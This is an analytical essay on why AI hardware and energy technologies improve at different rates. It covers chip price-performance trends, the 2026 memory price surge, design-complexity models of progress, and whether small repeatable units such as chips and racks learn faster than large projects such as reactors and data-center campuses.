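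This record covers only three years and one big change of generation, but a longer comparison gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It therefore provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar, a gain of about 49% a year over nine years.

Chips have also become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that performance per watt had doubled about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Processors use only about 40% of the power in an AI data center, and this gain doesn't automatically apply to the equipment that uses the rest.

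Memory is harder to place. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, fell at a rate of 0.45 a year over 37 years. But in the first quarter of 2026 alone, contract prices rose 93% to 98%, according to *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) by TrendForce, a market-research company. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second quarter. TrendForce then forecast another 13% to 18% for server memory in the third quarter, and 10% to 15% in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). If those forecasts are about right, memory will end the year at roughly four times its starting price.

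In Farmer and Lafond's data, a typical yearly shock to DRAM prices is 0.38 on a log scale. A fourfold price rise instead of the usual fall is a shock of about 1.8, nearly five times as large. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data, but a shock that size should almost never happen under the model's assumptions.

Future memory prices depend on whether the shock lasts. At the old rate of decline, memory would need about three years to return to its price at the start of 2026. On the random-walk view, that delay is permanent. But if the high price comes from a temporary shortage, new factories could bring it down much faster. There is good evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major makers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, had effectively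 sold out. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. But TrendForce forecasts that prices will still be flat or rising slightly at the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

This matters a lot for AI because memory now makes up a large part of the cost of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory grew from about half of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory of all kinds will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 49% trend for AI chips stops at the end of 2025, before these price rises, and leaves out the ordinary memory in the servers around the chips. The same calculation for 2026 could well give a worse result.

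The available rates for networking and power are older and cruder. Singh and colleagues' patent method gives high rates for networking, and Farmer and Lafond's cost data give low ones for most ways of generating electricity. Neither Farmer and Lafond's products nor the 50 largest patent technologies include transformers, which change the voltage of incoming power. The closest match is electric motors, which also consist largely of metal windings around iron cores.

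| Input | Improvement rate (k) | Time to double | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network routing and switching | 1.14 | 7 months | Inferred from patents, 1976–2015 |
| Memory (DRAM) per dollar, long run | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 37 years of costs, before 2015 |
| Fiber-optic transmission | 0.45 | 1.5 years | Inferred from patents, 1976–2015 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 0.40 | 1.7 years | Sales and prices, 2023–2025 |
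| AI chip performance per watt | 0.34 | 2 years | Leading chips up to 2024 |
| Solar panels per dollar | 0.10 | 7 years | Prices, 1980–2013 |
| Electric motors (closest match to transformers) | 0.09 | 8 years | Inferred from patents, 1976–2015 |
| Wind turbines per dollar | 0.04 | 17 years | 20 years of Danish costs |
| Gas-turbine power stations per dollar | 0.01 | No clear trend | 10 years of costs |
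| American nuclear power per dollar | Negative | Costs rose | 20 years of reactor costs |
| Memory (DRAM) per dollar, 2026 | About −1.4 | Price roughly quadrupled | Contract prices and forecasts |
| Data-center construction | No established rate | – | A gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build |
| Grid connection | No established rate | – | Measured by the wait |

Equipment that calculates, stores or moves information mostly doubles in performance every year or two, while the equipment that supplies its electricity takes seven years or more, if it improves at all. AI's hardware therefore has no single rate of improvement, and a forecaster who applies the chip trend to the whole system is assuming that the slower parts will stay a small share of the cost. Such shares can change quickly, as they already have because of memory prices.

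The last two rows need a different kind of evidence. A utility has to make the grid connection, and the customer mostly cares how long that takes. For construction, Epoch AI gives a build time of about two years for a gigawatt site, but without comparable figures for earlier years, we can't tell from this whether builders are getting faster or cheaper.

### Why the rates can mislead

All of these datasets favor technologies that succeeded. A product that never reached the market, for example, has no 30-year price record. Singh and colleagues also left out more than 11,000 small groups of patents and acknowledge that some may contain important emerging technologies. This bias matters little for chips, which have a long record of their own. It matters more for anyone who uses the average rate in these datasets to predict how fast a new kind of reactor or robot will improve, because the typical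 new technology may improve more slowly than the typical survivor.

The choice of measure can also change the rate a great deal. In Epoch AI's earlier work on AI hardware, the number of operations a chip performs per second grew by about 20% a year, and performance per dollar by 30%. The newer figure of 49% covers a different period, weights each chip by its sales and accounts for the precision of its calculations. Over ten years, annual growth of 20% gives a sixfold gain, 30% gives 14-fold and 49% gives 54-fold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

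Price data have limitations too. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers only the purchase of the chips, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. Epoch AI's 49% also excludes those costs, and it relies on manufacturers' stated peak speeds, which real workloads may not reach. It counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, so those chips look like better value than they would to an outside buyer. Farmer and Lafond note that nuclear power became more expensive partly because plants were made cleaner and safer, which a price per kilowatt-hour doesn't capture.

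Forecasters can't use even a perfectly measured price trend to predict when a new capability will arrive if, like Simon and Newell, they don't know how much computing it needs. Benson and Magee studied a case with a clearer target. They compared how much music a dollar could deliver over the internet and by mailing CDs, and hypothesized that online music would start to take off when the internet delivered more per dollar. The history of music and a similar comparison for video supported the hypothesis, though with some uncertainty about the timing.

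Their method worked because the cost of postage was a known target for the internet. Nobody knows the equivalent target for AI that could do a scientist's job. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much computing in about six years and 10,000 times as much in about 23. A forecaster who can't tell which of those amounts the job needs is therefore left with a 17-year range, based on price improvements alone. Bigger budgets and better algorithms would shorten both waits.

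## Why has computing improved faster than engines, reactors and aircraft?

Physics probably explains most of computing's lead. Shrinking a transistor brings larger gains than enlarging an engine, and engineers can change one part of a chip without disrupting the others. A rival explanation is that regulation and stagnant energy use have slowed progress in physical technology. This fits nuclear power fairly well, but it doesn't explain why lightly regulated machines also improve slowly. The reasons matter for AI because its hardware now uses so much power that it has some of the same problems as engines.

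### One stock of ideas for every field

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, by the engineers Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee, tries to explain why technologies improve exponentially and why their rates differ so much. In their model, inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The Wright brothers, for instance, borrowed constant balancing from cycling and steering with the wingtips from birds. Each successful combination can itself be combined with other ideas, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially.

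In the simplest simulation, every idea takes part in one attempted pairing per time step, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Each pairing uses two ideas, so the stock of ideas grows by an eighth per step, a growth rate of K = ln(1.125), or about 0.118. Progress is exponential only because inventors make more attempts as the stock grows.

Inventors can also run out of combinations. Ten basic principles, each used at most once in any invention, allow only 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations. In the model, science supplies new principles, and technology supplies the instruments that science needs. When a simulation started with only five principles and science added new ones slowly, progress came in bursts and averaged less than half the usual rate.

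Every field can draw on the same stock, so K is the same for chips and furnaces. The model turns K into a field's own improvement rate in three steps:

1. Designers have to fit new ideas into a product. If changing one component affects d components, counting itself, then a 1% increase in the stock of ideas gives the field only about 1/d% more ideas that work.
2. By assumption, 1% more working ideas lets designers change a key dimension, such as the width of a transistor, by 1%.
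3. Changing that dimension by 1% improves performance by about A%, where A is a scaling exponent that depends on the physics of the product.

Multiplying these together gives the field's improvement rate:

k = K × A / d

### What a 10% change in size is worth

When the features on a chip shrink, signals have less far to travel, so the chip can run proportionally faster. The number of transistors per unit of area also rises with the square of the shrinkage. Computation per unit of volume therefore varies with 1/s³, where s is the width of a feature, so A is 3. Shrinking the features by 10% multiplies performance by 1/0.9³, a gain of about 37%.

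A blast furnace's capacity depends on its volume, s³, but its cost depends mostly on its surface area, s². Capacity per dollar is therefore proportional to s, so A is 1, and enlarging every dimension by 10% raises capacity per dollar by only 10%. Real furnaces come close to this, since doubling capacity raises the cost by about 60%, which increases capacity per dollar by 25% while each dimension grows by 26%. Larger combustion engines also produce more power per unit of volume, because they lose proportionally less heat through their surfaces, but this gain shrinks as they grow.

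Making a technology larger also becomes impractical sooner than making it smaller. A furnace that grew by 10% in every dimension each year would be 117 times as tall after 50 years.

A field with A = 3 and d = 1 improves at 3K, nine times as fast as one with A = 1 and d = 3, which improves at K/3. Among the 28 technologies that Magee's group measured, integrated circuits improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and the fastest technology improves about 22 times as fast as the slowest. Basnet and Magee think that d could plausibly range from 1 to 6 and that A is three or four times as large for chips as for engines. Those figures allow a spread of up to 24-fold, slightly more than the measured one. But the upper limit of 6 for d is only a guess, and testing the role of A would require reliable exponents for at least ten technologies, which Basnet and Magee didn't have.

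### Why connections between parts slow progress

The division by d comes from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), which models invention as trial and error. An inventor picks a component at random and redesigns it, which gives new, random costs to that component and every other component it affects. The inventor keeps the redesign only if their total cost falls.

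Suppose that redesigning a component gives it a new cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that every component currently costs 0.1. A redesign that affects only one component has a 10% chance of reducing the total cost. If it affects two, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, and the chance is 2%. With three, it is 0.45%. The more components a redesign changes, the more likely a saving on one is to come with a higher cost for another.

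Over many attempts, cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, cutting the cost to a tenth takes about ten times as many attempts if d is 1, and 1,000 times if d is 3. If attempts grow in proportion to production, the formula becomes Wright's law. When γd is 3, the learning rate is about 20%, which is typical of real products.

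The long-run exponent does not depend on the number of components. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve faster than a gearbox with a few hundred parts if each transistor affects few others.

In most real products some components are more connected than others, and the hardest one to improve eventually dominates the cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design with one such bottleneck. Its cost barely moved for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. Designs with evenly spread connections improved more smoothly, which may be one reason Moore's law has been so regular.

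The model assumes that engineers redesign parts at random and can't rearrange a product so that its parts interact less, and neither is true of real engineers. The best test of it so far is by Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They took about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies and counted six words that often signal unwanted interactions, such as "prevent," "undesirable" and "fail." Technologies whose patents used these words less often did improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation.

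This supports the theory only modestly, because the word count is a crude measure. Aircraft patents had the highest count, consistent with the theory, but CT scanners had the lowest, though they are complex machines. Aircraft inventors may also write about failure so often because a failure in the air can kill people, regardless of how much the parts interact.

### Why machines that carry power are hard to divide up

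Daniel Whitney, a mechanical engineer at MIT, reached a similar view from experience. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had urged Whitney's team to design mechanical products the way engineers design chips. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) argues that this is impossible for machines that carry significant power. About 300 people could take a microprocessor with three million parts from design to full production in three years (900 person-years), while an airplane with as many parts might need 5,000 people for five years (25,000 person-years).

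Chip designers build most of a chip from a small library of tested standard parts. This works because a logic gate draws almost no power from the gate before it, and so behaves the same way wherever a designer puts it. But engineers have to match a turbine to its propeller, because each changes how the other behaves. To make the two as independent as logic gates, they would need a turbine the size of a house driving a propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

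Side effects are also easier to contain in a chip. A circuit that treats anything below half a volt as zero is unaffected by small disturbances. In a jet engine, harmful vibration can carry as much power as the engine's useful output, and the rotor must be balanced to within about 0.01% or it may tear itself apart.

Mechanical parts also tend to do several jobs at once, because a separate part for each job would make the machine too heavy or wasteful. The housing of a car's automatic transmission holds the gears in line, carries loads, keeps the oil in and muffles noise. Anyone who changes the housing has to check all of these functions, so it has a high d in McNerney's terms.

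Whitney's comparison makes chips look a little easier than they are. When Whitney asked people in the industry how hard chips are to design, they usually talked about how hard they are to make. But once a factory has solved those manufacturing problems, many different designs can use the same process. Solar panels don't fit Whitney's argument well, because they deliver power but work almost independently of one another. The amount of power may matter less than whether the parts have to be matched to each other.

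### How much room is left

Engines also have less room to improve. The best gas-fired power plants already turn more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so even a perfect plant would get only about 1.6 times as much electricity from the same fuel.

Computing began much further from its physical limits than engines, reactors and aircraft did. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used roughly 150 kilowatts to perform 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules per addition. The theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An addition involves many bits, but that still left room for energy efficiency to improve by around 20 orders of magnitude. According to a 2018 essay in City Journal, energy per logic operation has fallen more than 100-million-fold since the early days of computing. Engineers can also build an engine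 the size of an ant, according to the same essay, but it produces 100 billion times less power than a car's engine.

Limits on efficiency explain why engines can't save much more fuel, but not why they haven't become much cheaper to build. These limits also don't explain nuclear power's slow improvement, because conventional reactors extract only around 1% of the energy in mined uranium.

### Did regulation hold physical technology back?

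In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall argues instead that regulation and a growing hostility to energy use stopped the technologies that needed more energy, including flying cars and cheap nuclear power. American energy use per person had risen for generations before it leveled off in the 1970s.

Hall graded old predictions by how fully they had come true and compared the grades with the energy each technology needed. Predictions of technologies that needed little energy came true about as fully as forecasters had hoped. Arthur C. Clarke's global library, for example, gets 150% because the internet exceeded what Clarke had imagined. Energy-intensive predictions such as lunar bases, undersea cities and travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile did not come close to being realized. The grades are debatable, including the 90% for home robots,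 and communications satellites succeeded even though launching them takes a lot of energy. But the pattern resembles the gap between computing and aerospace in Albright's study.

The physical explanation predicts the same pattern, because the machines that use the most energy also tend to have the most troublesome interactions between parts. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases where they predict different outcomes.

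Electric motors and batteries are lightly regulated, so if regulation were the main problem, they should have improved much faster than reactors and aircraft, and perhaps nearly as fast as chips. In the measurements described earlier, both improved far more slowly than chips. I think this is the best evidence that physics accounts for most of the gap.

Timing would also help distinguish the two accounts, since Hall's implies fast progress until about 1970 and a slowdown afterward, while the physical account implies slow progress throughout. Koh and Magee's century-long average for engines can't show which is right, because an average can hide a slowdown. Airliners did stop getting faster around 1970, which is consistent with Hall's account, but physics could also explain this because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

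Nuclear power is Hall's strongest case. K, A and d are all positive, so the Basnet-Magee equation can produce slow improvement but not the rising costs of American reactors. Something outside the model must have raised those costs, and Basnet and Magee acknowledge that they left out regulation. A good test would compare similar reactors in countries with different rules. If costs fell by 30% a year wherever the rules were light, regulation would explain the whole gap between reactors and chips, and Hall would be right. If they fell by only 3% a year there, regulation would explain why American reactors became more expensive, but physics would explain why reactors everywhere improve more slowly than chips.

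### Is AI hardware becoming more like an engine?

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so a new chip could hold more transistors and switch them faster without giving off more heat per square millimeter. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without the transistors leaking too much current.

In the lecture *Constraints*, Whitney (2006) called heat the main obstacle to continuing Moore's law. Chip designers, computer makers and programmers had to work together to control it. A fan and heat sink could take up 100 times the volume of the processor. Whitney concluded that high power was making chips, once the model of modular design, more like jet engines.

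The Basnet-Magee equation gives a rough estimate of how much the end of Dennard scaling slowed improvement in chips. If shrinking a chip's features no longer makes it run faster, only the gain in density remains, and A drops from 3 to 2. A 10% shrink then improves performance by 23% instead of 37%, and the improvement rate falls by a third. But Whitney overestimated how severely heat would limit chips. Designers began using parallel computation and specialized chips, and the energy efficiency of AI chips has kept rising quickly.

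Power has since become a problem for the whole rack, the cabinet that holds dozens of AI chips. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draws about 120 kilowatts; Whitney's examples of power-carrying machines included a car at 100 kilowatts or more. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia plans later racks, of a design called Kyber, that will draw up to 600 kilowatts, according to Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*. Li (2026), in *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach 1MW*, reports that rising rack power is already forcing simultaneous changes in cooling, power delivery and building design.

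Air can no longer carry away the heat from the newest AI racks. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) describes the Rubin generation as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans. DIGITIMES put the cost of the cooling at about $55,710 per rack, 17% more than for the previous model but still small compared with the price of the rack, which runs into the millions.

Designers now have to consider all of this together. According to WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, Nvidia designed the processors, networking, power delivery and cooling "together as a single system rather than optimized in isolation." This is almost the reverse of how Whitney described chip design. When parts are designed together, a problem with one can delay the rest. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites analysts who blame the delay on the midplane, a circuit board inside the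 rack. McNerney's model would predict delays like this, though one case is weak evidence.

The interactions extend beyond the building, because the computers and the power plant now affect each other, like Whitney's propeller and turbine. During training, thousands of chips calculate in step and pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, whose power use drops by 80% almost instantly during these pauses. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, put the resulting swings at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second at the largest sites. Hossain, Chaudhuri and Sinha (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, warn that such swings can wear out the turbines in power plants. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the utility Dominion saw power oscillate about 15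 times a second for two hours in an area full of data centers.

Engineers can undo some of this coupling at extra cost. The prototype in *EasyRider* stores enough energy in the rack to spread a sudden drop in demand over tens of seconds, so the load on the grid changes only gradually. Nvidia has put 20 times as much energy storage into its Vera Rubin rack, and its standard designs let manufacturers mix and match trays and racks. The parts inside a rack have become more tightly coupled, but a buyer can still install racks one at a time.

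Hall's explanation now applies to AI as well. Computing used to need so little energy that limits on energy hardly affected it, but a data center can now draw a gigawatt. According to *EasyRider*, some recent data-center projects have failed to win approval because training could destabilize the grid. If Hall is right, AI hardware should run into trouble mainly where permits are hard to get, whereas if Basnet, Magee and Whitney are right, complete racks should improve more slowly than chips even in places that approve every project. The 49% trend for AI chips doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it leaves out the rest of the rack. Settling this would require tracking the full cost of installed racks, including power and cooling, over several generations.

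## Do small, repeatable units improve and spread faster than large, custom-built ones?

Factories make solar panels by the million, while a utility may build one nuclear reactor in a generation. Energy researchers call panels "granular" because they come in small, cheap, repeated units, and call large, costly, indivisible technologies like reactors "lumpy". Granular energy technologies tend to get cheaper and spread faster than lumpy ones, but the tendency is fairly weak. AI also involves both kinds, since its chips are granular but the factories, power plants and data-center campuses needed to make and run them are mostly lumpy.

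### What unit size predicts

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, measured each technology's typical unit by its capacity in megawatts and its cost in dollars. The two measures are so closely correlated that the researchers used them interchangeably. They then fitted lines to see what else granularity predicts. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

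| Outcome | Pattern | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow from 1% to 50% of the market | Shorter for cheaper units | 0.22 |
| Learning rate | Higher for smaller units | 0.33 |
| Number of component parts | Lower for cheaper units | 0.77 |
| Technical lifetime | Shorter for cheaper units | 0.80 |

The two strongest fits are also the least surprising, since expensive machines usually have more parts and owners expect them to last. The number of parts may not matter much in itself, because in the model by McNerney and colleagues, progress depends on how many other parts each part affects.

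The fits for learning and diffusion matter more to a forecaster but are much looser. Unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation in diffusion time (R² = 0.22). Wilson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out another influence, profitability. If small technologies also tended to be more profitable, part of the apparent effect of size would be due to profitability.

Size could still plausibly matter, because a manufacturer that makes thousands of units a week can try a change, measure the result and drop it if it fails. The builder of a power station may have to wait years to try a change on the next one. Short product lifetimes also help, because customers who frequently replace a product can switch to a better version sooner.

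Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, found a similar pattern in published learning rates for 41 technologies. Each tenfold reduction in unit size was associated with a learning rate about 1.5 percentage points higher. On their fitted line, technologies with units smaller than 10 kilowatts have learning rates above 17%, and those with units larger than 100 megawatts have rates below 11%. After 20 doublings of cumulative capacity, a technology with a 17% learning rate costs 2.4% of its original price, and one with an 11% rate costs 9.7%, about four times as much.

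The R² was again only 0.22, and even that may overstate the effect of size. Appliances, vehicles and other equipment that uses energy had an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 14% for storage and 10% for power supply. Equipment that uses energy also tends to be small, so the line could partly reflect some difference between air conditioners and power stations other than size. Sweerts and colleagues fitted the three groups separately and acknowledge that the results raise doubts about comparing across them.

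### Learning, or just bigger machines?

Learning rates for energy technologies usually measure how much cost per kilowatt falls each time total installed capacity doubles. But builders can double capacity by installing more units or bigger ones, and bigger units often cost less per kilowatt. The rate therefore mixes savings from experience with savings from size.

A "descaled" learning rate tries to separate the two. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, starts with published estimates of how unit size affects cost. Between one year and the next, the effect of size multiplies cost per kilowatt by

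(average size this year / average size last year)^α

where α is negative if larger units are cheaper per kilowatt. Healey removes this effect from the cost record and compares the remaining change with the number of units built, instead of the capacity.

For coal plants, Healey's central estimate of α is −0.15. Suppose one plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt and the next, twice as large, costs $900. Doubling the size multiplies the cost per kilowatt by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90, so size alone would lower it to $901, and experience accounts for about $1 of the $100 saving.

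Across Healey's datasets, the median learning rate per doubling of units fell from 9.3% to 2.9% after descaling. The rate fell from 30% to 16% for solar modules, which is still high, and from 6.6% to 2.5% for American wind turbines. For heat pumps it rose from 12% to 21%, because they became cheaper per kilowatt even though their average size had halved, which should have made them more expensive.

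Descaling matters for forecasts because units can't grow forever. The average coal unit grew from 14.5 megawatts in 1913 to 467 in 2000, and Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger plants explain almost three-quarters of the fall in American coal-power costs between 1908 and 1970. A forecaster who extended the old learning rate would be counting on savings that builders had mostly used up. Wilson and colleagues also found that granularity predicted descaled learning rates as well as it predicted ordinary ones, with an R² of 0.33, so the advantage of small units isn't just a result of how researchers usually measure learning.

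The descaled figures are uncertain, however, because estimates of α vary widely. For Danish wind turbines, Healey gets a learning rate of 7% with one published value of α and 40% with another.

Wind power also shows that making units larger can cut costs more than making more of them. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) estimate that doubling the size of an onshore turbine reduced cost per kilowatt by 13.5%, while doubling the number of turbines reduced it by 4.7%. They attribute 74% of the total change in cost to larger turbines.

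In their model, however, builders lose some of the savings from size if they make units larger too quickly. The largest size they can build without this penalty rises by a fixed amount each time the cumulative number of units doubles. For onshore wind, that amount is 2.2 megawatts. The penalty was substantial for coal plants, which grew quickly.

### Complexity and customization

Size may partly be a proxy for design complexity and customization. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, rate technologies as low, medium or high on each of these properties and sort them into three types. Type 1 technologies, such as solar modules and LEDs, are simple and standardized. Type 2 technologies are medium on at least one property and high on neither. They include wind turbines and rooftop solar systems, which combine standard equipment with adjustments for each site. Type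 3 technologies, such as nuclear reactors and the renovation of old buildings, are highly complex or highly customized.

In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judges a technology's complexity much as McNerney and colleagues do, by how many other components have to change when an engineer changes one. For example, a phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without further changes, but a wind turbine given longer blades may fall apart if nothing else changes.

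Simplicity alone doesn't make a product improve quickly. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, while a solar module takes hundreds. Schmidt says unpublished research suggests that the best combination is a simple product with a fairly complex manufacturing process. Chips also take hundreds of steps to make, so they fit this description well if, as Whitney argued, their parts interact in simple ways.

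A technology's position on the grid can change. Early wind turbine designs varied with local conditions, but manufacturers later settled on common platforms that they could adapt to cold or desert sites. Malhotra warns against forcing standardization, since a standard adopted too early can shut out a better design.

The grid is easier to use as a rule of thumb than to test. The study compared 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, which is few for nine boxes, and Malhotra told Roberts that nobody yet had a good measure of customization. Some of the cases are also open to dispute. Malhotra says a continuous nuclear program brought some cost reductions in France, but in the data Healey uses, the cost of French reactors per unit of capacity nearly quadrupled between 1972 and 1990.

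A technology's learning rate also changes over its life. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared early development with the period of accelerating growth that followed. The learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases, so a low early rate is weak evidence that the rate will stay low. The yearly rate of cost reduction rose in only 25 of 51 cases.

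### Does faster improvement mean faster spread?

In *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, Woo and Magee (2017) matched 18 products sold in the United States with the improvement rates of their main technologies, such as piston engines for cars and microprocessors for laptops. DVD players reached 10% of households in about three years, while dishwashers took about 50.

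Products with faster-improving technologies spread faster at first. After Woo and Magee controlled for price and type of customer, an improvement rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 24% faster growth from launch to 10% of the market. The link weakened as products became more common, and it was no longer statistically significant between 30% and 50% of the market.

Even the early link may reflect when the products launched rather than how fast their technologies improved. The seven products with slowly improving technologies all went on sale by 1936, and the 11 with fast-improving ones in 1965 or later. Later buyers were richer and more of them had electricity, so products launched in 1965 might have spread faster whatever their technology. All 18 products also eventually reached more than half of their market, so the study can't show whether fast improvement keeps a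 product from failing.

Personal computers are a clear exception. They took ten years to go from 10% to 30% of households, while refrigerators took six, even though microprocessors improved by 36% a year and electric motors by 3%. Households knew what to do with a refrigerator but may not have had much use for an early computer.

Cars are an exception to the rule that smaller units spread faster. They are fairly small units, but they took longer to spread than any other technology in the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, because they depended on new roads and changes in how people lived. Self-driving trucks might avoid some of that delay by using existing roads.

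Lumpy technologies can also spread quickly when governments back them. Dugoua and Noailly (2026) report in *Diffusion of Clean Technologies* that nuclear power went from prototype to early adoption within 20 years, while solar power needed more than 50. They define early adoption as the point when the first country reaches a 1% market share, so their figures cover the stage before the one Wilson and colleagues measured. Solar's granularity didn't help it much while panels were too expensive for most uses.

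Finally, some services have no small-unit version, such as long-haul flights, steel and cement, which are examples from Wilson and colleagues. A solar lantern provides electricity but can't run a refrigerator, while a grid connection can. Small units may also need more coordination when thousands of them have to work together, a familiar problem in AI training.

### Where AI's parts fall

The table below gives only rough magnitudes, because prices depend on the buyer and have changed quickly.

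| Part | Cost of one unit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model | Almost nothing | None until it runs |
| AI chip | Tens of thousands of dollars | Uses 1–2 kilowatts |
| Rack of chips | Millions of dollars | Uses 120–230 kilowatts |
| Large transformer | Millions of dollars | Carries hundreds of megawatts |
| Large gas turbine | $100 million or more | Generates hundreds of megawatts |
| Reactor | Billions of dollars | Generates about a gigawatt |
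| Advanced chip factory | Tens of billions of dollars | Uses 100 megawatts or more |
| Gigawatt campus | Tens of billions of dollars | Uses a gigawatt |

A model copy is the most granular item, but only as a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Running it takes about four to six Blackwell chips to hold that terabyte in memory, and more to serve many users. Each additional copy running at the same time therefore needs at least $100,000 of hardware.

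Chips and racks have the traits that help small units improve quickly. Manufacturers make them in large numbers, customers replace them within years, and a new design can correct the faults of the last. If the trend line from Sweerts and colleagues applied to AI, a one-kilowatt chip would have a learning rate of about 18% and a one-gigawatt unit about 9%. The line comes from energy technologies and fits even those loosely, so the claim that the smaller unit would learn faster is more believable than the exact rates.

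Chips can be small, repeatable units even though the factories that make them are large and custom-built. Solar panels also come from large factories, and Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger factories explain more than a third of the fall in panel costs from 2001 to 2012. The factory's size matters more when demand jumps, because ordering another thousand chips is much faster than building another factory to make them.

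The campus is harder to classify. A gigawatt could supply about 8,300 Blackwell racks if cooling and other equipment used none of it. A campus therefore resembles a solar farm, a very large project made of small, identical units. Solar farms also benefit from size. Pratama and colleagues found that doubling the number of panels in a project reduced cost per kilowatt by 21.5%, largely because the panels share wiring, land and other site costs.

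A solar farm can deliver half its power when it is half built, whereas a reactor delivers none until it is complete. A data center campus falls in between. Its owner can open one building while crews finish the next, if the site already has enough power and cooling. The substation and grid connection are much harder to build in stages, and the finished racks can't run without them.

How large a campus has to be also depends on the work it does. Many smaller sites can easily share the work of answering users' questions, but training the largest models is harder to divide because long distances slow the exchange of results between chips. Developers can link several sites, but for now a group of small data centers can only partly replace a large one.

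### How far can prefabrication go?

Builders can make a campus more granular by moving work into factories. They can order complete electrical rooms, cooling units or sections of a data hall, test them before delivery and connect them on site. In Malhotra and Schmidt's terms, this moves the building from customized toward mass-customized, much as common platforms did for wind turbines. Factory workers also repeat the same task in one place, where a fault in one module can lead to a correction in the next.

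Prefabrication probably has a modest effect on the total cost of a data center campus, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of the bill. Suppose that buildings, power equipment and cooling account for 30% of the cost, and that prefabrication raises their learning rate from 11% to 17%, the difference between large and small units on the line fitted by Sweerts and colleagues. After an eightfold increase in cumulative construction, the campus would cost only about 4% less than without prefabrication.

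Prefabrication could save more time than money, since a factory can build cooling units while another crew prepares the ground. This brings the opening date forward only if construction is holding up the project. If a campus has to wait three years for a grid connection, finishing the building in one year instead of two won't let it open any sooner.

Standard modules also work best when their contents stay the same, but AI racks are changing quickly. A module designed for Blackwell racks can't accept Nvidia's planned Kyber racks without changes, so builders may have to redesign it before they have made many copies. The jumps in power between rack generations also resemble the rapid increases in unit size that carry a penalty in the model by Pratama and colleagues, although nobody has estimated that penalty for racks.

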